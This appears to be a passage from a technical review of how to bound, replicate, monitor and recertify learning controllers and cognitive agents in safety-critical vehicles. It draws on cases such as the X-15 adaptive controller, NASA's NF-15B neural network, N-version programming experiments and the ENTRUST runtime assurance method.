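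A restart can also bypass a limit on how fast parameters change. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) raises the concern that a learning controller may have to restart in flight. If the controller then returns to its factory settings, a parameter may jump across its whole permitted range. The developer therefore has to test sudden jumps within the range as well as gradual changes.

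### Limits on learned rules

Engineers cannot constrain a new Soar rule by setting a minimum value, as they can with a numerical parameter. A more promising approach is to limit what learned rules may do. The original rules could exclude every option that is unsafe in the present situation, and learned rules could then only rank the options that remain. If $A(x)$ is the set of options that the original rules permit in situation $x$, the agent always chooses from $A(x)$, however many rules it learns.

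This would fix the problem in the earlier example of the drone near a hill. The drone became unsafe when it learned to prefer descending before it had learned to reject descending towards high ground. If engineers include the rejection rule from the start, the learned preference for descending cannot cause harm there. They would have to use Soar's "prohibit" preference, because a learned "require" preference can override an ordinary rejection.

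Developers could enforce the limit by modifying Soar to inspect each chunk before adding it. The inspection would need to confirm only that the chunk ranks existing options and does nothing else. Checking a rule's form should take far less time than the 21-second model check described earlier, though someone would still have to verify the inspection program.

Two gaps would remain. First, the original rules may rely on stored facts that the agent can change, such as a map of high ground, so the limit has to cover those facts too. Second, a series of choices can be dangerous even if each is safe by itself. Waiting for a minute is harmless, but a drone that keeps choosing to wait will eventually run out of power.

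### Dreany's unmanned boat

Dreany's (2018) dissertation, *Safety Engineering of Computational Cognitive Architectures within Safety-Critical Systems*, is the closest attempt to apply such limits to a cognitive architecture at sea. It describes a decision-support model for an unmanned surface vehicle controlled by a cognitive architecture. The model combines methods for weighing several aims at once with expert systems, fuzzy logic, machine learning and genetic algorithms.

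The model identifies key safety parameters that engineers can use to assess whether the boat is performing safely, then bounds the decisions that affect them. Dreany studied the boat's safety both in simulation and in a real maritime environment, and says that cognitive technology in safety-critical systems is usually studied only in simulation.

This approach limits the agent's decisions instead of the changes in its memory, so it could suit an agent whose future rules nobody can list in advance. If distance to the nearest vessel were a key parameter, for example, the agent could learn any new rule that did not bring it too close. But the approach would protect only against hazards covered by the chosen parameters. A boat that kept its distance from other vessels could still run aground if water depth were not one of them.

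The method of choosing the parameters therefore matters as much as the limits. Machine learning and genetic algorithms can find quantities that mattered in past data, but they may miss a hazard absent from that data. Dreany also wanted a model that changes dynamically. If the parameters or their limits can change in service, they need fixed limits of their own, or they could drift like the 20-metre separation.

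Trials at sea can reveal faults that a simulator misses, such as those caused by spray on a camera, but they cannot establish a very low accident rate. By the arithmetic used earlier for flying hours, 300 hours without a dangerous decision would show with 95% confidence only that such decisions occur less than once in 100 hours. The work is best treated as a way to organise the safety engineering of such a boat, since it does not prove that the boat's learning is safe.

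### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

Flight control provides much better evidence about limits on adaptation, although its systems adjust numbers rather than learn rules. The earliest important case is the X-15, a rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to push against. The same tail movement had a far greater effect at lower altitudes.

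Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers. The third had the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, the amount by which the control surfaces move in response to a given error. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 compared the rate of rotation the pilot had asked for with the actual rate, and moved the surfaces in proportion to the difference. It raised the gain until the surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, a sign of approaching instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

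The designers therefore did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the controller did not need to measure the air around it. Pilots found the controller most helpful during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Its higher gain damped out unwanted motion before the air became dense. In the other two aircraft, pilots often had to give their full attention to control.

The gain had an upper and a lower limit. Engineers had also added fixed-gain channels in case of an electronic failure, and because these ran all the time, they kept the total gain from falling too low. The upper limit gave less protection because it was the same at every altitude, and a gain that suited thin air was far too high for dense air. During descent, safety depended on the MH-96 reducing the gain in time.

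Slack in the mechanical linkage could absorb small movements, so sometimes the warning oscillation did not appear and the gain stayed too high. A large command from the pilot could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch was using all the available movement.

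### The accident of 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the third X-15, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after release, electrical arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to disturb the aircraft's power supply. The arcing continued for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights, and the data reaching the ground became erratic, but ground control let the mission continue.

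The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. Just under half a minute after Adams reported the spin, the aircraft came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces from one limit to the other at 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault set off the accident and that loads from the oscillating surfaces destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, but the evidence suggests he forgot. They think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

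In NASA's slightly different 1971 account of the break-up, the saturated controls could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and these motions continued until they overstressed the aircraft. On either account, the adaptive controller did not cause the original emergency but made recovery much less likely.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That count is weak evidence for or against adaptation. The adaptive aircraft made 65 of the 199 X-15 flights, so if every flight had been equally risky, a single fatal accident had about a one-in-three chance of involving it. The case against the MH-96 depends on how it behaved in the last seconds of the flight, and even then other failures contributed. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*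 (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasises that faults in the power supply and instruments affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion.

Six years earlier, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They assumed that the electrical fault removed 80% of the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the controller's gains oscillated. The simulated controller could not recover from the spin, although Adams had.

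They then replaced the MH-96 with a more modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight despite the same fault. When a control surface reaches the end of its travel, the new controller calculates how much of the remaining error arises because the surface cannot move any further, subtracts that part, and adapts only to the rest. This deals with the kind of saturation that had made the MH-96 adapt incorrectly.

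Dydek and colleagues go too far in saying that a modern controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely. The 80% loss was assumed rather than measured, though it reproduced most of the known events. A better controller also would not have repaired Adams's instruments or changed the decision to continue.

A more direct remedy would have been to lower the maximum gain as the air became denser. But that would have required a reliable measurement of air density, which the MH-96 was designed to work without. Limits that depend on the situation often have this drawback, because the component that enforces them needs reliable information about the situation.

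### NASA's neural network on an F-15

NASA later put tighter limits on a neural network that it tested on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that researchers let the network learn in real time during flights in 2006, while they injected failures through the flight control system. NASA planned to test only within a limited range of flight conditions.

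The network added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. A simplified diagram in slides by Bosworth, an engineer on the project, shows only seven weights for pitch. With the symbols simplified, each weight $w$ changed according to

$$\dot{w} = -G\,\bigl(e\,b + \lambda\,|e|\,w\bigr),$$

where $e$ is the error to be corrected, $b$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $\lambda$ pulls the weight back towards zero. If $b$ never exceeds 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, a weight that starts at zero cannot grow beyond 2, because at that size the pull is as strong as the learning.

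The designers also set explicit limits on the weights and a dead zone on the error. Inside the dead zone, the error counts as zero and the weights do not change. This prevents the network from learning noise when the aircraft is already flying well.

Further protection came from outside the network, which ran on a separate research processor while the flight-critical computer held the safety monitors. A "floating limiter" confined the network's output to a band that could move only slowly. Like the rate limit in the separation example, this stops sudden jumps but can let a slow drift through, so the design also needed limits on the total.

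In one test, engineers changed the signals to the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, to make the aircraft behave as if it had become less stable. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation improved the stability margin, a measure of how far an aircraft is from losing stability.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes another test, in which engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two moving surfaces of the tail. A jam on one side makes the aircraft roll when the pilot wants only to raise or lower the nose. The network had to separate the two motions again. Test pilots rated how well the F-15 handled in formation flight, with and without the network.

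Nguyen lists pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the motion worse, among the problems of the F-15 project. Limits on the network cannot fully prevent these oscillations, because the pilot is adapting too. If the pilot learns to push harder and the network also learns to correct the motion, the two corrections together may be too large.

Jacklin also describes a "confidence tool" that the project tried for judging the learning as it happened. The tool estimates how much the network's weights are varying, without needing their correct values. In a test with a two-degree stabilator failure, it reported high confidence while control errors were small. That is encouraging, but an assessor would also need to know how often the tool reports high confidence when the network is wrong.

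The network had less authority over the aircraft than the MH-96 did, and its learning was limited in more ways. The flights are good evidence that engineers can let a small network learn in a crewed aircraft under close supervision. They are weaker evidence about real damage, because the aircraft was intact and the engineers had chosen the failures, so the engineers could set limits to suit them. The designer of an airliner cannot do this for damage that nobody has foreseen.

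### Retraining while the back-up is in control

Another way to limit learning is to separate it from control. Neural Simplex, a variant of Sha's Simplex architecture, uses a neural network as the main controller and retrains it after the monitor has handed control to the verified back-up. The network still proposes commands during this time, but they do not reach the motors, and training penalises any that would have led to an unrecoverable state. When the vehicle is safe again and the network's proposals have become acceptable, it can resume control.

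The safety argument still depends on the monitor and the back-up, so it does not require the retraining to succeed. Successful retraining only reduces the number of take-overs.

Retraining can also make the network worse at ordinary driving, because the new examples come mostly from states near the edge of the safe region. Mixing in older examples helps. A developer could stop the network from learning while it is in control, so that each new version drives only after a set of tests. The tests must finish while the back-up can still keep the vehicle safe, which is easy for a parked van but not for an aircraft that is short of fuel.

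It is harder to decide what the tests should examine. Jacklin mentions tools that extract readable if-then rules from a trained network, but says they have proved useful for networks that finished training beforehand. An agent such as Soar has an advantage because its new rules, called chunks, are readable from the start. It could store the chunks it forms while the back-up is in control, and use them only after a program has checked their form and tried them in simulation.

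### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Engineers want the system to learn so that it can handle conditions they could not predict, but they have to set the limits by predicting what it will need. Limits narrow enough to verify may therefore exclude the changes that make learning worthwhile. Nguyen describes the same conflict in adaptive flight control, where bounds on the parameters make a controller more robust but less accurate in following the pilot's commands.

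Suppose a controller may raise its gain to at most 1.5 times the normal value. If ice reduces the effect of a control surface by 20%, a gain of 1.25 times normal restores the normal response, and the limit does not interfere. If damage halves the effect, the controller would need to double its gain but can reach only 1.5 times normal, so the pilot gets 75% of the normal response. That is better than the 50% available without adaptation, but it may not be enough to land.

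Supporters of such limits usually reply that a system can gain a lot from learning within a small range. Most vehicles usually operate in ordinary conditions, where they need only modest adjustments for worn tyres, different loads and individual users. The co-pilot, for example, can learn to withhold many unwanted alerts, and it loses little by always warning of serious disagreements. Designers can also set wide limits where a mistake only wastes fuel and narrow ones where it could cause a collision. If experience shows that a limit is too tight, they can ask the authority to approve a wider one.

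This reply is convincing for fine adjustment but much less so for severe damage or unfamiliar situations. Nguyen notes that even a controller with bounded parameters may become unstable if the aircraft's behaviour changes substantially. Widening the limits after review does not help a crew whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing. Letting the system exceed its limits in an emergency would face Rushby's objection to disabling a monitor after damage.

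Limits on a cognitive architecture's learning are easiest to justify when it learns only to rank options that engineers have already shown to be safe. An agent restricted in this way could learn which of six approved landing sites is usually free, but it could not learn to use a seventh, even if all six were blocked.

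## Redundancy when the copies can learn

An agent restricted to six safe landing sites still needs a working computer. Aircraft designers fit several channels, each with its own computer and often its own sensors, so that the flight can continue if the hardware in one fails. The system identifies the failed channel by comparing it with the others, but learning in service makes that comparison less reliable.

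### How channels cover for each other

A fault-tolerant system can keep operating safely after a component fails. It has to detect the fault, identify the faulty component, isolate it and carry on with the rest. *SIFT*, a set of lecture slides on an early fault-tolerant computer, adds reconfiguration, in which the remaining processors follow a new task schedule.

Two channels can reveal a fault by disagreeing, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough if the system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

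An aircraft that cannot fly without its computers usually needs at least three channels and a voter, which compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. For measurements, the voter can take the middle value. If three sensors read 99, 101 and 250, it uses 101. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes how NASA's F-8 research aircraft did this. After one sensor failed, the computers averaged the other two. After a second failure, they used a default value and disabled any function that needed the sensor.

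A recovery block runs programs one after another instead of in parallel. The computer saves its state, runs the main program and tests the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and runs an alternative. Sha's sorting example, which keeps bubble sort in reserve, is similar. Software can easily restore a list, but it cannot undo a rudder movement. A learning agent would also have to discard whatever it learned during the failed attempt.

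Suppose each of three channels has a probability $p = 10^{-3}$ of failing during a flight. Two-out-of-three voting fails if at least two channels fail:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This is over 300 times better than one channel, but only if the failures are independent. That is a fair assumption for parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not necessarily hold for design faults in software. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a software error shut down the back-up guidance unit. The main unit ran the same software and shut down for the same reason a moment later, and the rocket broke up.

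If a tenth of each channel's failures are common to all three, the probability becomes

$$10^{-4} + 3\,(0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 10^{-4}.$$

Voting is now only ten times better than a single channel, and adding more channels would not reduce the first term. The common share would have to fall to about 0.3% before common failures were as rare as independent double failures.

### Healthy copies that disagree

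A voter that compares exact outputs assumes that working copies agree. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) gives two conditions for this: every working copy must receive every command, and all must process them in the same order. If the operations are also deterministic, the working copies never diverge, according to *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (2016). A deterministic learning rule satisfies the determinism condition. In a vehicle, however, each channel may have its own sensors and clock, so the copies don't receive quite the same inputs.

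The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter that NASA flew in the 1980s, had this problem even though its computers did not learn. Rushby explains in *What FM can offer DFCS Design* that its three identical computers ran unsynchronised because the manufacturer feared that lightning or interference could disable all of them through a shared timing signal. Regenie and colleagues count nine flight-control failures in 177.2 flight hours. Seven occurred because the computers switched control modes at slightly different moments. On flight 44, timing differences and sensor noise led each channel to classify the others as failed, although no hardware had broken, and the pilot flew home on a single digital channel.

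The F-8's computers, which were synchronised to within about 10 microseconds, had no software failures in flight in roughly 1,750 hours. Comparing this record with the F-16's probably exaggerates the benefit of synchronisation, because the F-16's software was far more complex. A simple unsynchronised back-up on the F-8 also worked without trouble. Regenie and colleagues conclude that complexity matters a great deal and that synchronisation alone does not determine reliability.

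Tiny differences between channels can matter when software compares a number with a threshold. If one channel calculates an altitude of 999.9 feet and another 1,000.1, a rule that tests for 1,000 feet will give different results in each. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) show in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that independently written programs cannot guarantee consistent results from such comparisons when their numbers have finite precision.

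A Soar agent makes many such comparisons, and learning can make their consequences permanent. If only one of the three channels reaches an impasse and learns a chunk from it, that channel may keep disagreeing with the others even when all three receive identical inputs, as the two survey boats did.

Soar's random choice between equally good operators causes more frequent disagreement. With six tied options, three healthy copies choosing independently will all choose differently with probability

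$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{4}{6} \approx 56\%,$$

so more often than not the voter will find no majority. Giving the copies the same random seed helps only while they make the same random draws in the same order.

### Keeping the copies in agreement

The most direct remedy is to make the copies agree on their inputs before they act. In each cycle they exchange readings, settle on one set and process it in the same order. *LogAct* (2026) takes a similar approach for language-model agents, using a shared log of events. Copies of the component that holds the conversation history can replay the log to reach the same state. The component that carries out actions cannot be copied this way, because part of its state is in the outside world.

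Agreeing on inputs takes time in every cycle, and if the channels accept a wrong reading, they all use it. A broken channel might also send different readings to different neighbours. Without digital signatures, the system needs at least four channels to reach agreement despite one fault of that kind.

Designers can instead synchronise what the copies learn. The channels might replace each learned number with the median of their three values, or accept a new chunk only if two of them have formed it. This filters out mistakes caused by one bad sensor, but not mistakes that come from shared experience. If all three learned to approach a landing pad on calm days, all three may fail to account for wind, and the voter will not detect the resulting errors because the channels agree. Such failures count towards the common share in the arithmetic above. If they made up only a tenth of each channel's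 failures, the failure probability would already be $10^{-4}$.

A tolerance band lets the copies differ a little. The F-16's voter allowed a difference of 15%, plus a margin for how fast the value was changing, and excluded a channel after four bad values in a row. But a band wide enough to allow for differences between healthy copies can also hide a fault. The X-29, another experimental aircraft, used the air-data probe on its nose as long as it roughly agreed with two side probes. Rushby reports that if the nose probe had failed at low speed and read zero, the reading would still have been within the band and the aircraft would have become unstable. Engineers discovered this in simulation, after 162 flights had been at risk.

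Learning can also carry healthy copies out of any fixed band. Suppose each channel keeps a learned correction, and every update adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If nothing pulls the corrections together, the difference between two channels after $n$ updates has a standard deviation of

$$0.001\sqrt{2n},$$

which reaches 0.1 after 5,000 updates. At one update a second, that takes less than an hour and a half. A band of 0.1 would then be too narrow for two healthy channels about a third of the time. If each update also shrinks the existing difference by 1%, the standard deviation settles at about 0.01 and the band is ample. Tolerance bands therefore suit learned numbers that the data keep correcting. They are no use for a choice between separate actions. The average of a 20-degree left turn and a 20-degree right turn is straight ahead, into the obstacle that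 both turns would avoid.

The last remedy is to vote on whether an action is safe instead of which action is best. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that manage computer networks. In its example, two agents respond to a full disk by clearing different directories. Both actions may be safe, but a classical voter would treat the difference as a fault. Under the proposal, independent verifiers would check whether each action is permitted. In the air taxi, channels that prefer different landing sites could still agree that a proposed site is within range and clear of obstacles.

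This suits a learning agent best, because the safety limits can stay fixed while the agent's preferences change. However, the voter no longer detects a channel that makes poor but permitted choices. The system also has to follow one channel's plan as long as that plan passes the checks. If it switched channels every cycle, an aircraft might turn back and forth between two safe sites until it ran out of fuel. The checkers can also make the same mistake. He and Yu describe three monitoring agents, built on the same family of models, that all mistake a brief network delay for a hardware failure.

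### Independent programs with the same faults

Synchronised copies cannot protect a vehicle from a mistake they share, so a designer might use different programs instead. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. This should make the system much more reliable if the programs fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in 1986.

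Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to work separately, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

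Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers on a computer in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attribute these two faults to the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and shared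 faults occurred across both universities.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, varying the agent software, the language model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
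| Inputs on which several should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which several did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The main fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent this error.

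Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. With independent failures it would have been far lower. The 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, and each group contains three pairs, so an average group would have failed on only about

$$3 \times \frac{115}{1{,}128} \approx 0.3$$

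inputs in a million.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes reporting the fraction of the expected gain that a voting system achieves. For these failure counts, that fraction is about two-thirds. But a safety case depends on the failures that remain, and there were roughly 400 times more of them than independence predicts.

The two experiments show that a developer cannot simply multiply the versions' failure probabilities, though each covers only one small program and neither shows that N-version programming is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that critical aircraft software requires.

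### Diversity among learned models

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes that AI systems combine different kinds of module, such as a neural network and a rule-based system. Tests of learned models suggest that such differences help, but less than one might hope.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran object-detection neural networks on camera images from a driving simulator. The first network was right on 80.6% of objects. With five different networks, at least one was right on 95.6% of objects, and all five were wrong on the other 4.4%. If their errors were independent, five networks that were each wrong on a fifth of objects would all be wrong on only about one object in 3,000.

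Similar designs shared more errors. With two networks from the YOLO family, at least one was correct on 84% to 85% of objects. With two less similar networks, FCOS and SSD, the figure was 93%. But more diversity also meant less agreement. All five networks were correct on only 62.8% of objects, so a voter that required all five to agree would discard many correct detections.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In Nagao and Machida's tests, a vote among four networks scored 0.609 on a standard measure of accuracy, above the best single network's 0.588, but adding a fifth, weaker network reduced the vote's score to 0.559. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of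 the time on average.

More accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Developers could at least try to choose models that are less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found, across 38 language models, that a measure of how differently two models generate their outputs helps predict whether they share failures.

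A measurement made before approval may no longer hold if the models learn in service. Three different agents in one vehicle make the same trips and learn from the same events, so their errors may become more alike over time.

### Self-diagnosis and simpler behaviour

Conventional channels test their own hardware, but a working processor can still run a badly learned rule. A cognitive agent can in principle look for the cause of a problem, as the Remote Agent's diagnosis component did on Deep Space 1. It could also trace how a fault has affected its knowledge. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose that agents share an identical log of evidence and record the evidence and earlier conclusions that support each new conclusion. If a laser scanner turns out to have been loose for a week, the agent can remove the conclusions that depend on that week's readings and keep the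 rest.

So far He and Yu have only preliminary results from simulated cloud computing. The method should suit Soar's chunks, because Soar already traces the reasoning behind each one. It is less suitable for preferences learned by reinforcement, where a single number may combine the effects of thousands of experiences. In either case, a person or a system must first discover that the scanner was loose.

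Self-diagnosis also needs protection from the faults it is meant to detect. BSC, a supercomputing centre in Barcelona, sets out the aim for SELENE, a computing platform that would monitor itself and use AI to adapt to its conditions, with strong isolation to preserve safety. Steinert (2022), in *Safety Critical, High-Performance Systems based on COTS Multicore Processors*, adds dissimilar safety components to off-the-shelf processors, so that one design fault is less likely to disable both, and analyses particular designs with fault trees. Both sources deal with the computer and not with what the agent has learned.

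After a fault, the agent can fall back to simpler behaviour in steps. It might stop learning, then discard its learned rules and return to the approved set, and finally hand control to the verified back-up. Returning every channel to the approved rules also makes the copies agree again, but the vehicle loses useful adjustments, such as an allowance for worn brakes, when it may already be damaged.

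Developers have to test these simpler modes as thoroughly as the normal one. HiMAT was a remotely piloted research aircraft that NASA flew in the late 1970s and early 1980s. One version of its back-up system first returned the aircraft to straight and level flight, then held its heading and altitude, and made it circle if no command arrived within 25 seconds. On one flight, one of the two decoders for radio commands failed, and the software changed how it filtered the signals from the ground. The aircraft kept flying but no longer accepted the commands to lower its landing gear, so it landed on its belly. Regenie and colleagues note that if the other decoder had failed instead, the fault might never have been discovered.

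## Rechecking and reapproving a system after it has changed

An operator can keep what an agent has learned and renew the safety evidence, instead of returning the agent to its approved rules. A person or a program must then check the changed system and decide whether its approval still holds.

### Moving part of certification to run time

*How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* argues that if software adapts at run time, some of its verification should move to run time too. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes how this could work. A formal safety argument shows that a system $S$ meets a requirement $R$ as long as certain assumptions hold:

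$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R.$$

Suppose engineers have proved that a drone can always return to base if the headwind stays below 15 metres per second. An onboard monitor can keep comparing the headwind with that limit and warn when the proof no longer applies. Rushby wants such monitors to supplement the work done before approval, not replace it.

The properties to monitor should come from the safety case, because software can meet all its detailed requirements while the aircraft is in trouble. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The back-up did not take over because the computers had not both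 reported failure. Rushby blames faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked each computer against its requirements would have found nothing wrong. A monitor for a system-level property, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour", could have raised the alarm.

Checking at run time has a large advantage for a learning agent because the checker has to examine only the behaviour the system is actually adopting, not the huge number of behaviours it could adopt (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014, *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*). In the earlier example with 30 candidate rules, the checker would examine one rule set instead of about a billion.

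### A change checked in under two seconds

ENTRUST, a method for building software that reconfigures itself, is the most fully developed scheme of this kind. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) tests it on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the water. For every 10 metres it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules. It can change its speed and switch sensors on or off.

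In one test the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four readings a second. Sensor 3 then slowed to one reading a second. At that speed the vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors could take only about 18 readings in that distance, of which about 13 would be accurate enough.

The controller detects the new rate and enters it into a probabilistic model of the sensors. It can choose from 147 combinations of seven sensor settings and 21 speeds. The PRISM model checker calculates the expected number of accurate measurements and the energy use for each combination. The controller rejects every combination that breaks either limit, then picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. Here it chose sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

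If no setting passes the check, or the check takes more than two seconds, the vehicle stops. Calinescu and colleagues used Uppaal to prove this fail-safe rule before deployment. They could not do the same for the limits on measurements and energy, because nobody knew in advance how the sensors would degrade. The safety case therefore starts with gaps. After each change, the controller fills these gaps with the new results and saves that version, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle used a particular setting on a given day.

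During 2,100 simulated seconds of sensor faults and recoveries, the controller chose correctly each time. Checking all 147 combinations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop. Calinescu and colleagues also used the method for a currency-trading system with 64 combinations, whose fail-safe is to place no order.

The time needed for the check grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors have 63 possible settings, which combine with the same 21 speeds to give 1,323 combinations. If each still took 10 milliseconds, the check would take 13 seconds, exceeding the two-second limit. Calinescu and colleagues consider the present version suitable for hundreds of combinations, and suggest that storing earlier results and checking likely changes in advance could allow it to handle more.

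The model also depends on how quickly the data reveal a change. A drop from four readings a second to one shows up almost at once. If a sensor instead began to give one wildly wrong reading in 100, the controller would need about 300 readings, or 75 seconds at four readings a second, to have a 95% chance of receiving even one wrong reading. Until then, a safety case updated from operating data would still show the old error rate with high confidence.

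The changeover also needs checking. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) say in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that requirements must hold before, during and after an adaptation. The underwater vehicle switches the new sensor on before it switches the old one off, so all three briefly draw power. That hardly matters here, but a vehicle that replaced its steering rules one at a time could temporarily run on a dangerous mixture of old and new rules.

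### Applying the scheme to learned rules

ENTRUST chooses among settings that engineers listed beforehand and does not learn new rules. Much of the procedure would still apply to a Soar agent if the developer modified Soar to hold back each new chunk until a checker accepted it.

Take the earlier drone that has lost its radio link near a hill. The stored condition is that it must never descend when there is high ground ahead. Rule A makes it prefer descending to holding altitude, and rule B rejects descending towards high ground. The checker might deal with them like this:

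| Proposed change | What the model shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add rule A | The drone descends towards the hill | Refuse, but keep A on file |
| Add rule B | The drone holds altitude | Accept |
| Add rule A again, now that B is in use | The drone holds altitude | Accept while B remains |
| Remove B to save memory | The drone descends towards the hill | Refuse, unless A goes too |

A test record containing only "rule A: passed" would mislead the assessor. Each test record must identify the whole rule set, the model version, the condition tested and the result.

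Speed would also be a problem. The slower of the two Uppaal checks on the learning drone described earlier took about 21 seconds. At that rate, if an agent formed a chunk every 10 seconds, it would propose 360 in an hour and the checker would process 171. Checking them in batches would help, but if a batch failed, the checker would still have to identify the rules responsible.

The agent can keep using its old rules while it waits. A day's delay hardly matters if the new rule saves a little fuel. But if the new rule compensates for a broken wing, 21 seconds may be too long, and the old rules may now be unsafe.

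Checking the finished rule also doesn't make the learning itself safe. Eder and colleagues discuss factory robots that learn a task by watching a person do it. While exploring, such a robot may try a bad action beside a worker. They add that the robot's movements can differ from the person's because its hand is a different shape, so a safety assessment of the demonstration may not cover what the robot learns from it. Their position paper recommends building safety constraints into the learning algorithm, but they have not tested this.

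### Certificates with conditions

Sometimes a system needs rechecking because the machines around it have changed. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for this. Engineers write and verify the certificate beforehand, but leave open which of its guarantees applies. *Overture*, an introduction from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute behind the method, describes how a tree of "and" and "or" conditions links each guarantee to the demands it depends on.

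A lorry following another at 20 metres per second might have a certificate that guarantees safety at a gap of 10 metres, provided the radio works and the lorry in front is guaranteed to announce any braking within 0.1 seconds. If either condition fails, the certificate might guarantee safety only at 30 metres, using radar. When the two lorries meet, they can compare certificates and choose the gap with a few yes-or-no tests, which take far less time than searching a model.

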